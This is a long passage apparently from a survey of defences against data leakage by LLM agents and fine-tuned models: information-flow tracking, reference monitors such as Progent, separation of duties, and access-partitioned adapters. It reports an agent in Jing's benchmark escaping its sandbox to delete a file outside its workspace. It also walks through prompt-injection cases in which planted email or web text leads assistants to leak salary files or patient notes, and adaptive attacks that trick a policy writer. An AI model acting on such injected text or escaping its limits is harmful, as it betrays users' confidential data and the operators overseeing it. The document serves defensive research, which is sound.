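Simple tracking tools look for copied text, but models rarely copy exactly. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which a research agent reads a web page containing instructions to put a confidential patient note into its report in "polished analyst language". The report reveals the patient's cancer and treatment without repeating the note word for word. In another example, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory and puts it in a report three days later. By then, a system that tracked labels only during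 the first session can no longer trace the forecast to its source.

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs after a run. It records where each piece of text came from, including text that passed through memory, and checks whether its wording or meaning appears in a later action. If neither does, it asks a model whether the agent would have taken that action without the suspect text.

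They tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Their FIDES baseline missed 92 and raised 106. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, which combines the two kinds of error into a score from 0 to 1.

These figures probably understate what FIDES can do. The baseline raised no alarms on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests it did not work properly there. The baseline also mostly looked for a path from a source to an action. In Costa and colleagues' design, by contrast, labels carry over to whatever a model writes, so a paraphrase of a secret stays secret, and a tool call prompted by a poisoned web page would be untrusted. NeuroTaint avoids the resulting label creep by looking for evidence of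 actual influence.

The memory example shows a gap in any system that discards labels between sessions, although SPA stores them with the data. NeuroTaint could help a company find such gaps, but it cannot prevent a leak because it reports the flow only after the email is sent.

### Whether FIDES leaves enforcement to the model

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) makes the more serious claim that "the LLM backend" performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement. If so, an attacker who confused the model could disable the protection.

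The algorithm Costa and colleagues published for FIDES contradicts this. The model proposes a tool call, and ordinary code checks the call's labels against the policy before running it. If the check fails, the code aborts the call, whatever the model has concluded. The September researchers did not run FIDES, explaining that it served a different purpose and that its public code did not fit their benchmark. Their criticism therefore rests on a description of FIDES that the algorithm does not support.

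Their attacks still raise the question of what counts as sending data. In one, the attacker shares a page that mixes true and invented details about a person and asks the agent to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing confidential, but it reveals which details are true by leaving them in place. Whether FIDES would stop this depends on whether its policy treats a deletion as a message to the page's readers. A developer could easily apply the policy to emails and posts but forget deletions.

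The study's three attacks extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent whose prompt told it to verify identities and obtain consent. The researchers' defence, FlowSeal, reduced leaks to between 0% and 3.3% across their tests. Ordinary code in FlowSeal intercepts every outgoing call, but a separate model decides whether the content reveals a protected record. The researchers' proof of confidentiality holds only if that model never wrongly approves a message. FlowSeal leaves more of the final decision to a model than FIDES does.

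### Harms that are only text

All of these systems control an agent's actions, but some attacks work only through the text it writes. An outsider's email could make the quarantined model write Alice a false summary, in which the company's auditors have a new address and are waiting for the salary file. If Alice believes the summary and sends the file herself, no tool call breaks a rule. CaMeL's developers explicitly say that preventing misleading text is not one of their goals, according to Narisetty and colleagues, who expect the problem to grow as people act on more of what agents write.

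The exclusion also affects how researchers count attacks. In one AgentDojo travel case, CaMeL's answer quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the planted text as a successful attack. CaMeL's developers did not consider this a real failure. Costa and colleagues left out the same kind of case when they reported that no genuine attack had succeeded against FIDES.

Costa and colleagues mention that FIDES could check the label on its final answer as well as on its tool calls. But any summary of an outsider's email is labeled untrusted, so the check would reject accurate summaries as well as misleading ones.

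## Limits enforced outside the model at each tool call

CaMeL and FIDES change how an agent plans its work and handles data. A company that already has a working assistant may prefer to leave the model unchanged and restrict what it can do. A reference monitor, which is ordinary software placed between the model and its tools, refuses any call that breaks a rule. The outsider's email may still fool Alice's assistant, but the resulting request fails unless the rules permit it.

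These rules usually check details of the call itself, such as the tool's name, the recipient or the file path. Most don't check where the data in the call came from, so they stop some thefts and miss others.

### A compartment for each application

Some assistants let outside companies supply apps, each with a plain-language description and functions that the model can call. The apps usually share one context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes how a malicious email, read through a mail app, can make the model fetch documents from a cloud drive app and send them out. In one test with no attacker, a travel app asked for "personal" information and received the heart condition that the user had mentioned to a medical app.

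IsolateGPT runs each app in a separate process with its own model instance and memory. A central hub takes the user's request, chooses an app and passes it the data it needs. The software that carries messages between the hub and the compartments contains no model, so injected text cannot change their route. If Alice's mail app needs a file from the shared drive, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The mail app's model works out that it needs a function for fetching files, and its compartment asks the hub for one.
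2. The hub returns the format that the request and the reply must follow.
3. The mail compartment sends a request in that format. The hub asks Alice for permission, and adds a warning if its own plan for her request did not involve the drive.
4. The drive compartment fetches the file and returns it through the hub, again with Alice's consent.

Alice can give lasting permission for two apps to work together, but the system still requires her to confirm irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

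Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on a GPT-4 system. Without compartments, 20.2% succeeded, while with them 7.6% got as far as a permission request, which always carried a warning. These figures aren't directly comparable because the user decides whether to approve each request, and people who approve everything out of habit would let some of the attacks through. IsolateGPT, the system with compartments, did as well as the unprotected system on ordinary tasks and added less than 30% to the running time of about three-quarters of the queries.

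Attacks within a single app are outside the design's scope. Alice's mail app holds the outsider's message, the rest of her mail and the function for sending, so the compartment does not separate the attacker from the mail. The only remaining protection is the request for consent before sending.

The hub is another weak point because, as Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) found in *ACE*, a model in it reads the apps' raw output. In their test, a malicious taxi app returned text that made the hub overstate a competitor's fare. Wu and colleagues had reported that their design stopped a similar attack.

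### Progent's rules

A compartment limits which apps can interact, but not what each app may do for a particular request. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a particular recipient or a text pattern. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, the agent receives an error message with an instruction to continue the user's task some other way.

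The right rules depend on the request. Alice's assistant needs the mail tool to send Bob an update but not to summarise her inbox. A fixed list that allowed both tasks would let an injection use the mail tool during the summary. Progent therefore has a language model write rules for each request. The model receives only the request and the available tools, so an outsider can't influence the rules at this stage.

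The rules may have to change during the task, as with Alice's to-do list. After each tool call, the model decides whether the rules might need updating, without seeing what the tool returned. If they might, it reads the result and proposes new rules. An injection in the result can then reach the model, so Progent checks the proposed rules with ordinary software.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

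*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds any, the update is an expansion and needs approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a guarantee Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In their AgentDojo runs, 6% of updates were expansions.

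The guarantee limits changes to the rules, but it does not make the first set correct. If the model starts with rules that are too loose, the solver will not reject them. For a to-do list, someone also has to approve the new permissions, which carries the same risk as endorsing the list.

Conseca, which Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian proposed in 2025, also generates a policy for each request from trusted context. Shi and colleagues object that it has no equivalent of the solver's check. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which fixes the maximum permissions before a coding agent reads any project files and gives each sub-agent only some of them. The injected action was executed in 3 of 75 attacked runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 when all the sub-agents had the same permissions.

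*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) combines rules with the split between trusted and untrusted agents. The system replaces untrusted text with an identifier and checks its use in sensitive operations.

### Alice's assistant under one rule set

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to read this week's mail and the budget folder, then answer Bob's question about why his team is short of money. The salary file is in the folder. A model might write these rules:

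| Tool | Allowed when |
|---|---|
| Read email | The message arrived this week |
| Read file | The file is in the budget folder |
| Send email | The only recipient is Bob |

The outsider's email tells the assistant to send the salary file to an outside address. The second rule allows the assistant to open the file, but when it tries to send the file, Progent blocks the call because the recipient is not Bob. Better wording in the email would not change the result. If the injection gets the rule writer to add the outside address, the solver reports an expansion, and the theft still fails unless someone approves the change.

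Now suppose the email says that company policy requires the full salary table in every reply about budgets. The assistant copies the table into its answer to Bob. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the reply goes out, even though Bob isn't allowed to see the salaries. The same leak could happen without an injection, as in the earlier budget reply.

A permitted channel can also carry data to the outsider. If the request includes looking up prices online, a fourth rule might allow the assistant to fetch web pages. The injected text could then cause the assistant to fetch a page whose address contains the salaries. Limiting the rule to approved sites would help, but an approved site may pass data on, as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak.

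A stricter rule could use Progent's text patterns to search the email body for salary figures, but a paraphrase would get past them. A more general fix is to check where the text came from, as FIDES does. Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent lacks this check. It is difficult to add to a finished agent, because software with access only to tool inputs and outputs cannot track how the model turned earlier outputs into later inputs.

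Shi and colleagues treat attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs as out of scope. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope is "not a confidentiality mechanism", because a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data.

### Progent's results and an independent rerun

With GPT-4o as both agent and rule writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while keeping utility about the same. On Agent Security Bench, another set of injection tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

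Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these runs, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The initial rules, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Having a person review the rules and every expansion reduced it to zero, assuming the reviewer would reject a malicious address. The researchers also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, since its permissions would allow that booking.

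Narisetty and colleagues reran the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as both agent and rule writer. They paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal and ran the experiment three times. The percentages are averages over those runs, and the task columns show how often the agent completed the user's task under the standard attack.

| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
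|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The rerun confirms that Progent stops most of the benchmark's attacks even when a small, weak model writes the rules. But with Progent, the agent completed far fewer Slack and workspace tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The small model may have left necessary permissions out of its rules, which would explain why Shi and colleagues saw no comparable drop in completed tasks with GPT-4o.

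The evidence on Progent's security comes only from the banking and Slack results, because no workspace attack succeeded even without a defence. In a typical workspace case, the model read an injection in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question.

### Attacks on the rule writer

The adaptive attack in the table targets the rule writer, the one part of Progent's protection that depends on a model. The injected text presents the malicious action as a necessary step that the user has already authorised, so that the rule writer will permit it. On average, this attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to Progent's defence.

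Shi and colleagues had tried three adaptive attacks. One added a reminder to update the policy and permit the necessary tools, and another used AgentVigil, an automated search for effective injections. None raised the success rate by much, even when every policy expansion was approved. The rerun supports that result on a second model.

This is still much less testing than the trained defences went through when Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences in their study. The rerun covered one defence and one weak model, and its adaptive attack was a single hand-written template with no automated optimisation. Narisetty and colleagues also say they did not try an attack that reaches its goal using only permitted calls. Putting the salary table in the reply to Bob is an attack of this kind, and it would not require changing the rules.

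Other recent tests do not close this gap. *AgentDyn*, which appeared before the rerun, measures whether agents remain useful with defences in place, including on tasks where outside text contains helpful instructions. Nearly all the defences that had done almost perfectly on older benchmarks did poorly on it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its results show that Progent and CaMeL have problems assigning policies and block too much.

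*Evolution Under Fire* (November 2026) also ran Progent on AgentDyn, with GPT-4o writing the rules and GPT-4o mini doing the tasks. Policy updates were off, which is the default in the software that connects Progent to the benchmark. With updates off, an injection cannot get GPT-4o to loosen the rules, but the agent also cannot gain the new permissions that a to-do list might require. No published test seems yet to have combined live updates with an optimised attack that stays within the permitted calls.

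### Planner, policy gate, executor and auditor

Offices have long required one person to request a payment and another to approve it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applies this principle to an agent that runs commands on a computer. The design assumes that an attacker may fully control what the agent asks for, and it divides the work into four roles:

1. The planner drafts an action, either as a command or as a structured record giving the operation and the file paths.
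2. The policy gate, which is ordinary software with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the request fails.
3. The executor checks the approval again and then runs the action.
4. The auditor reviews a log of decisions and actions on a schedule.

In the first version, the gate approved a description of the action, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and have the executor run the new version. In Jing's final design, an approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once. Having the executor check the bytes raised the block rate for attacks on approved actions from 61.3% to 90.3%. The same check could stop anyone from adding the salary file to an email to Bob after Alice approves it.

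Jing tested the design on 313 cases, of which 117 were working attempts to disguise a forbidden command, for example by writing a file's path in an unusual form. The headline attack success rate covers only those 117 cases.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the command text | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

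The sandbox, which limits the files that the agent's commands can change, accounts for the final drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. It also caused all the wrongful refusals, blocking six of the 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), partly because it did not allow writing to a temporary folder that the gate allowed.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran commands against the actual sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The close match is largely a coincidence, since the simulation predicted none of the five successes. One was a genuine escape, in which the agent deleted a file outside its workspace because the file was on a different drive.

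Jing also tested simply telling a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. In a smaller sample of the disguised commands, Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% and GPT-6 Astra let through all of them. In these figures and those for the four-role design, a request for confirmation counts as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own request.

The benchmark tests destructive commands, such as deleting protected files or downloading and running a program. It does not test whether the gate would stop an email that sends a salary file to a permitted recipient. The auditor might notice the email later if the log were complete, but early versions of the log lost 9.7% of entries when two processes wrote at once and 31.3% when eight did. A file lock fixed this but made each entry take about 4.5 times as long to write.

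## Training separate model parts for separate permissions

Progent's rules and FIDES's labels control data that reaches an assistant during a request. Neither stops Bob from asking a model about salaries it learned in training.

A company could avoid the problem by fetching private files for each request instead of fine-tuning on them. But Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) point out in *DOMBA* that retrieval alone may not teach a model an organisation's writing style or vocabulary. A fine-tuned model also needs less text in its context, which makes each request cheaper. Several research groups have looked for ways to train on restricted documents without exposing them to everyone who uses the model.

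### The all-documents rule

*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, proposes a strict rule for companies that fine-tune a public model on sensitive documents. A user may access the resulting model only if that user may read every document used in the fine-tuning. To build a model for a particular group, the company must therefore fine-tune it only on documents that everyone in the group can read.

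Under this rule, a single closed file among ten thousand is enough to bar Bob from the model. The rule is this strict because models mix what they learn from different documents. Nobody can reliably trace an answer back to the documents behind it, so there is no reliable way to limit Bob to answers that came from files he may read. Even without memorising a file word for word, a model tuned on personnel documents could explain the company's pay policy to Bob in its own words.

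The rule treats a fine-tuned model as if it would reveal everything it was trained on. This is pessimistic, since most of the book-extraction experiments by Ahmed and colleagues recovered only a small part of the text. Bhatt and colleagues accept this because they want a guarantee that holds however clever the person asking is.

### Why cleaning, filtering and added noise fall short

A company could clean the training data first, using software to delete repeated passages, which models memorise more readily, or to remove names and identity numbers. But much of what a company wants to protect, such as a plan to close an office, is not personal data and would still be secret with every name removed.

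Data-loss-prevention software can filter the model's output, but it looks for patterns such as card numbers. It cannot detect whether a sentence in an answer to Bob came from a file that Bob is not allowed to read.

Differential privacy comes closest to a guarantee. It adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the finished model. Let *T* be the training procedure, let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *S* be any set of possible trained models. The procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if

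Pr[*T*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*T*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

When ε is small, someone who studies the model can learn little about whether a given record was in the data. Bhatt and colleagues object that developers often have to choose a large ε to keep the model useful, and that the definition protects one record at a time.

Company secrets tend to be spread over many records. Suppose *k* emails discuss the office closure. To compare a dataset that contains them with one that does not, change one email at a time. Each change can multiply the probability by up to *e*^ε, so the bound after *k* changes is

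*e*^ε × *e*^ε × … × *e*^ε = *e*^(*k*ε).

With ε = 1, the factor for one email is about 2.7, but for ten emails it is about 22,000, which is too large to give the company a useful guarantee. The bound describes the worst case, so the real leak may be much smaller. To bring the limit for all ten emails back to 2.7, the developers would have to set ε to 0.1 for each email, and the extra noise would make the model worse. Segal and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which protecting a group of documents on one topic made models perform too poorly to be practical.

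Differential privacy is also meant to hide individual records while letting the model learn general trends, whereas *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) aims to protect the trends as well. If 300 emails mention the closure, the closure is a trend in the data, and a model trained with differential privacy could learn it and reveal it to Bob while hiding every individual email.

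### Access lists as a graph

Under the all-documents rule, a company must choose which documents to use and who gets the model. At one extreme, it could train a model for each employee, which would cost far too much. At the other, it could train one model for everybody, using only files that the whole company may read, but that model would know little about any specialised task.

Bhatt and colleagues treat the choice as a graph problem. They draw a point for each document and for each user or group of users, and connect a user to a document if the user is on its access-control list. A safe model corresponds to a biclique, which is a set of users and a set of documents in which every user is connected to every document.

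Suppose a company has four users, A to D, and four documents. All four users may read document 1. A, B and C may read document 2, A and B may read document 3, and only A may read document 4. The company has four sensible models to choose from.

| Users who get the model | Documents it can train on | User-document pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| A, B, C | 1, 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
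| A, B | 1, 2, 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The access lists permit ten pairs, but no single model covers more than six. Two models cover six, and choosing between them means deciding whether it matters more to let C use the model or to train it on document 3.

If an administrator names the group in advance, the software only has to go through the documents and keep those that everyone in the group can read. Without a named group, it has to search for the block with the most pairs. That problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

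1. Take each distinct access list in turn as a candidate set of users.
2. Collect every document that all of those users may read.
3. Add any other user who may read all of the collected documents.
4. Discard the block if it has too few users or too few documents, according to minimums set beforehand.
5. Among the blocks that remain, choose the one with the most user-document pairs.

In the example, a minimum of three users would break the tie in favour of A, B and C.

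The shortcut finds the best block whenever that block's users exactly match some document's access list, which Bhatt and colleagues expect to be common in companies where a few lists govern most files. Otherwise, it can miss the best block. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. The best block gives B and C both documents, covering four user-document pairs. But no document has the access list {B, C}, so the shortcut finds a block that covers only three pairs.

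Counting pairs also does not account for how useful a document is for the task or how many people a listed group contains. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving important users and documents more weight, but leave this for future work. They do not measure how well models trained on these blocks perform, so the loss of quality that comes with the guarantee is unknown.

### Copilot Tuning

Bhatt and colleagues say that Copilot Tuning, a commercial product from Microsoft, uses their initial solution. Microsoft (2025) announced the product in May 2025 as a way for companies to train models on their own data and workflows. The customer chooses the security groups that will use the model and selects training files from its shared drives. According to Microsoft's FAQ, the software leaves out any file that those groups cannot read and suggests other groups that would let it include more files. In the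 example above, if a company chose groups A, B and C, the software would leave out documents 3 and 4 and might suggest A and B instead.

The check depends on access lists, which can change. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the system copies the chosen files and records their permissions at the time of tuning. Later edits to the files do not change the copy, and the data-loss-prevention and retention policies on the originals do not apply to it. If C loses access to document 2 a week after tuning, the model still contains what it learned from that document. Bhatt and colleagues list changing permissions and incorrect access lists among the problems that still need work.

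Sharing is another weak point because the owner of a tuned agent can change who may use it at any time, and the guide describes no check that would stop the owner from adding D to a model trained on document 2. Microsoft's overview promises that tuned agents respect the access lists of their training data and return only what each user may see, which seems to require such a check. The FAQ more cautiously advises customers to treat each model as a copy of its training data.

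Removing data is also slow. If someone whose data was used to train the model makes a valid deletion request under European privacy law, the company has to retrain it.

Few customers have been able to try any of this, because the preview was open only to organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. According to a Microsoft notice in itelio's *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, tuning through the existing templates would stop by August 20, 2026, but existing agents would keep working. Microsoft planned a new preview for September and general release for December.

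### One fine-tuning for each silo

The all-documents rule wastes data when one model has to serve people with different permissions. A company with separate stores of data (silos) could instead train a model for every combination of silos that someone might be allowed to see, but ten silos would require up to 1,023 models.

SecureLLM needs only ten fine-tunings for ten silos. Each produces a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a frozen base model behaves. The adapter for the personnel silo is trained only on personnel data, and ordinary software attaches it only for users with permission to read that silo. Alice's assistant would run with the personnel adapter, and Bob's would run without it. The rule still holds, because every weight that Bob can query was trained only on data he may read.

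Combining adapters is harder than keeping them separate. Alabdulkareem and colleagues tried several published methods that add or average the adapters' weights or outputs, but these performed badly. Their own best method runs the base model once with each adapter and gives each possible next token the highest score it received in any run. They reasoned that most questions concern one silo, so one version of the model will be confident while the others are uncertain.

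Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested this on translating English questions into SQL. The layout of each database was the secret, so a model that had not trained on a silo could not know the names of its columns. There were three silos, and some questions needed data from two or three at once. They scored each answer by the number of edits needed to turn it into the correct query, divided by the length of that query, so zero is perfect. The table gives averages over single silos and combinations, all with Llama-2-7B.

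| Questions | Insecure model trained on all silos and combinations | Insecure model trained on all silos | Separate adapters, highest score | Separate adapters, added (best earlier method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by fixed rules | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Reworded by ChatGPT | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Column names replaced by animal names | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 1.70 |

The separate adapters did about as well as one model trained on all three silos together, but that insecure model set a low standard. On the generated questions that spanned silos, it produced a fully correct query at most 1.7% of the time. A query with a few wrong parts usually returns the wrong data, so neither approach answered these questions usefully. Alabdulkareem and colleagues call matching the combined model as much as one could hope for, and they expect a stronger base model to do better. The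 best method also runs the model once for each silo a user can access, so a manager with access to ten silos would cost about ten times as much to serve as a user with access to one.

### Choosing one adapter at a time

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) also trains one adapter for each access group, but it usually attaches only the one most relevant to the question. A small separate model compares the question with sample documents from each group and ranks the adapters. Software removes the adapters the user has no permission to use, then attaches the highest-ranked one left. A ranking mistake can worsen the answer, but it cannot attach a forbidden adapter.

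The researchers used pages from 21 websites and treated each site as an access group. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured how well it predicted the second half. Their measure, perplexity, is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty. At a perplexity of 4, the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

| Base model | User without access to the site | User with access | With the correct adapter | Same adapter retrained without those pages |
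|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 16.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 68.0 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 15.4 |

Separate adapters also make it easier to delete data, as the last column shows. When a company has to delete a document, it retrains only the adapter trained on it. Fleshman and colleagues estimate that this can be 80 times as efficient as fine-tuning again on the whole collection.

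The system chose the correct adapter between 69% and 81% of the time. Averaging the two or three highest-ranked adapters gave poor results. With two, Mistral's perplexity rose to 34.8, worse than for users with no access, and Gemma's rose to 588. AdapterSwap therefore suits questions whose answer lies within one group. Alice could ask about salaries or about the budget, but a question that needed both might get a poor answer.

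The test also measured recall of the training pages, so it shows that the model can recall documents with the right adapter but not with the wrong one. It gives little evidence about how much the adapters help with new work.

### Two models that check each other

DOMBA lets every user benefit from restricted documents without revealing any one document's secrets. Segal and colleagues divide the access levels into two halves and train a model on each half. During text generation, the system combines the two models' predictions so that a token gets a high probability only if both models assign it one. If only one model was trained on a file containing Bob's salary, the other should not give the true figure an especially high probability compared with other numbers.

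They first measure how strongly a model favours a token *t* after a context *c*, compared with a typical token. They call this the relative probability,

rp(*t* | *c*) = *p*(*t* | *c*) / GM(*c*),

where GM(*c*) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to all tokens in its vocabulary. The combined model then assigns

*p*(*t* | *c*) = *f*(rp₁, rp₂) / Σ *f*(rp₁, rp₂),

with the sum running over all tokens. The function *f* must stay close to the smaller of its two inputs. Segal and colleagues use either the minimum or the harmonic mean, 2*xy* / (*x* + *y*), which is never more than twice the minimum.

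Suppose the model trained on personnel files gives Bob's true salary a relative probability of 1,000 and the other model gives it 2. The ordinary average is 501, so the salary would probably appear in the answer. The harmonic mean is about 4 and the minimum is 2, so either would give the true salary almost no advantage.

The researchers also prove a limit. For each of the two models, the combined model's relative probability for a token can exceed that model's by a factor of at most

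λ × √MAE(*c*).

MAE is the typical disagreement between the two models, again as a geometric mean over all tokens. λ is 1 for the minimum and 2 for the harmonic mean. The paper shows that no way of combining the two models can guarantee a factor below √MAE for every token, so the minimum achieves the best possible bound. The protection is strong when the two models agree on most tokens and differ only on the secrets.

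For each access level, a second training step takes the model that has not seen that level's documents and fine-tunes it on them. Both models have then been trained on the material, so the combined model can use it for people with that level of access.

Segal and colleagues tested DOMBA on 10,829 recipes, with ten types of dish as access levels, and on 22,742 film reviews, with 50 films as levels. The table below gives three of their six measures, and lower is better on all three. Perplexity on new documents from a user's own level measures the model's usefulness. In the secret inference test, an attacker tries to tell a real secret, such as an actor's name or an unusual ingredient, from a decoy, and a score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing. In the canary test, they planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in one level's training data. A score of *s* means that a fraction (1/2)^*s*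 of phrases of the same length are more likely under the model than the planted one.

| Model | Perplexity, recipes / reviews | Secret inference, recipes / reviews | Canary score, recipes / reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 / 41.6 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 14.5 / 28.0 |
| A separate model for each level | 27.9 / 54.2 | not needed | not needed |
| Two models, ordinary average | 17.8 / 43.6 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 14.8 / 23.9 |
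| DOMBA | 16.9 / 42.5 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 2.9 / 2.4 |

DOMBA was nearly as useful as the unprotected model and far more useful than separate models, each of which had little data to learn from. It also leaked much less of the canary, a phrase planted in the film reviews. The unprotected model ranked only about one in 270 million phrases above the canary, while DOMBA ranked almost a fifth of phrases above it.

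These results come from a 117-million-parameter model released in 2018, which is much smaller than the models companies would use today. The researchers chose it because a newer model could probably have answered questions about the films and recipes already. They did not test users with several access rights. Each answer also requires running two models.

DOMBA's more basic limitation is that it breaks the all-documents rule. Bob's requests go to models that have trained on files he isn't allowed to read, and the protection depends on the two halves sharing no secrets. If personnel and finance both discuss the office closure, and their files end up in different halves, both models will have trained on it and the combined model can repeat it. Departments that share secrets must therefore go in the same half, which is impossible if a chain of shared secrets connects every department to every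 other. Segal and colleagues assume this is rare because organisations handle many separate topics, but they have not checked. The assumption seems doubtful for a company where managers copy each other on most mail.

### FlexOlmo

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, works at a larger scale. It is meant for hospitals, banks and publishers that want to contribute to a common model without handing over their data. Whoever runs the model can also include or leave out each contributor's part according to the user's permissions.

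FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every layer contains one feed-forward network, a block of weights that processes each token in turn. A mixture-of-experts model has several such blocks in each layer, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them should process each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues instead train them separately, in these steps:

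1. They train a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each data owner copies the public model's feed-forward blocks to make a new expert. The owner then trains the copy on private data while keeping the public expert and the rest of the model frozen.
3. The owner also trains a router embedding, a list of numbers that describes the kind of text the expert is good at. It starts as the average of the embeddings of a sample of the owner's documents.
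4. The owners send in their experts and router embeddings, and the developers add them to the public model. No owner's data leaves its premises.

All the experts are trained alongside the same frozen public model, so they can work together without having been trained together. When owners trained their experts without this shared model, average performance fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

For a token that the model represents as a list of numbers *x*, the router multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* whose rows are the router embeddings, one for each expert. This gives each expert a score, *r*(*x*) = *Wx*. The output of the layer is

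*y* = Σ softmax(*r*(*x*))ᵢ · *M*ᵢ(*x*),

where *M*ᵢ is expert *i* and the sum covers only the *k* experts with the highest scores. The softmax function turns scores into positive shares. In the full model, with eight experts, four of them process each token. Each private expert also receives a small handicap, because its owner has compared it only with the public expert and never with the others.

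Developers remove an expert by deleting its blocks and its row of *W*. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. A company could likewise leave out the personnel expert whenever Bob is asking.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues report an average gain of 41% over the public model, but the gains calculated from their listed average scores are smaller. The average rose from 36.9 to 47.8 with four experts (about 30%) and from 42.4 to 52.4 with eight (about 24%), so the 41% must come from some other calculation. Most of the gain came from fields that the public training text barely covered. The score on mathematics rose from 8.1 to 50.7, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, rose only from 57.0 to 59.9.

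A more informative comparison is with a mixture of experts trained on all the data together, which scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo and 51.5 with the same amount of data and twice the computation. FlexOlmo's 47.8 falls between the two, so keeping the data apart did little harm to performance. The "private" data were public collections of code, news, mathematics and other text standing in for closed ones. None had the overlapping permissions of a real office, where one employee may be allowed to see some of the data behind several experts.

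### What the router reveals

FlexOlmo's router embeddings leak a little information themselves. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, object that FlexOlmo makes each owner publish the average embedding of its private documents. This average could show roughly what the documents are about, though it does not reveal any single document. A competitor might learn, for example, that a company has been writing a lot about bankruptcy.

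The leak is slightly smaller than the objection implies, because the average is only the embedding's starting point. The owner then fine-tunes the embedding along with the expert, so the published numbers are no longer exactly the average, though they may still be close to it.

MetaMoE mixes public text into the average. Each owner picks *m* public documents that resemble its *N* private ones, and publishes

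*e* = (*N* / (*N* + *m*)) · μ(private) + (*m* / (*N* + *m*)) · μ(public),

where each μ is an average embedding. An outsider can calculate μ(public) and may know *m*, but needs *N* to recover the private average. Jiang and colleagues prove that the private average is safe as long as the owner keeps *N* secret.

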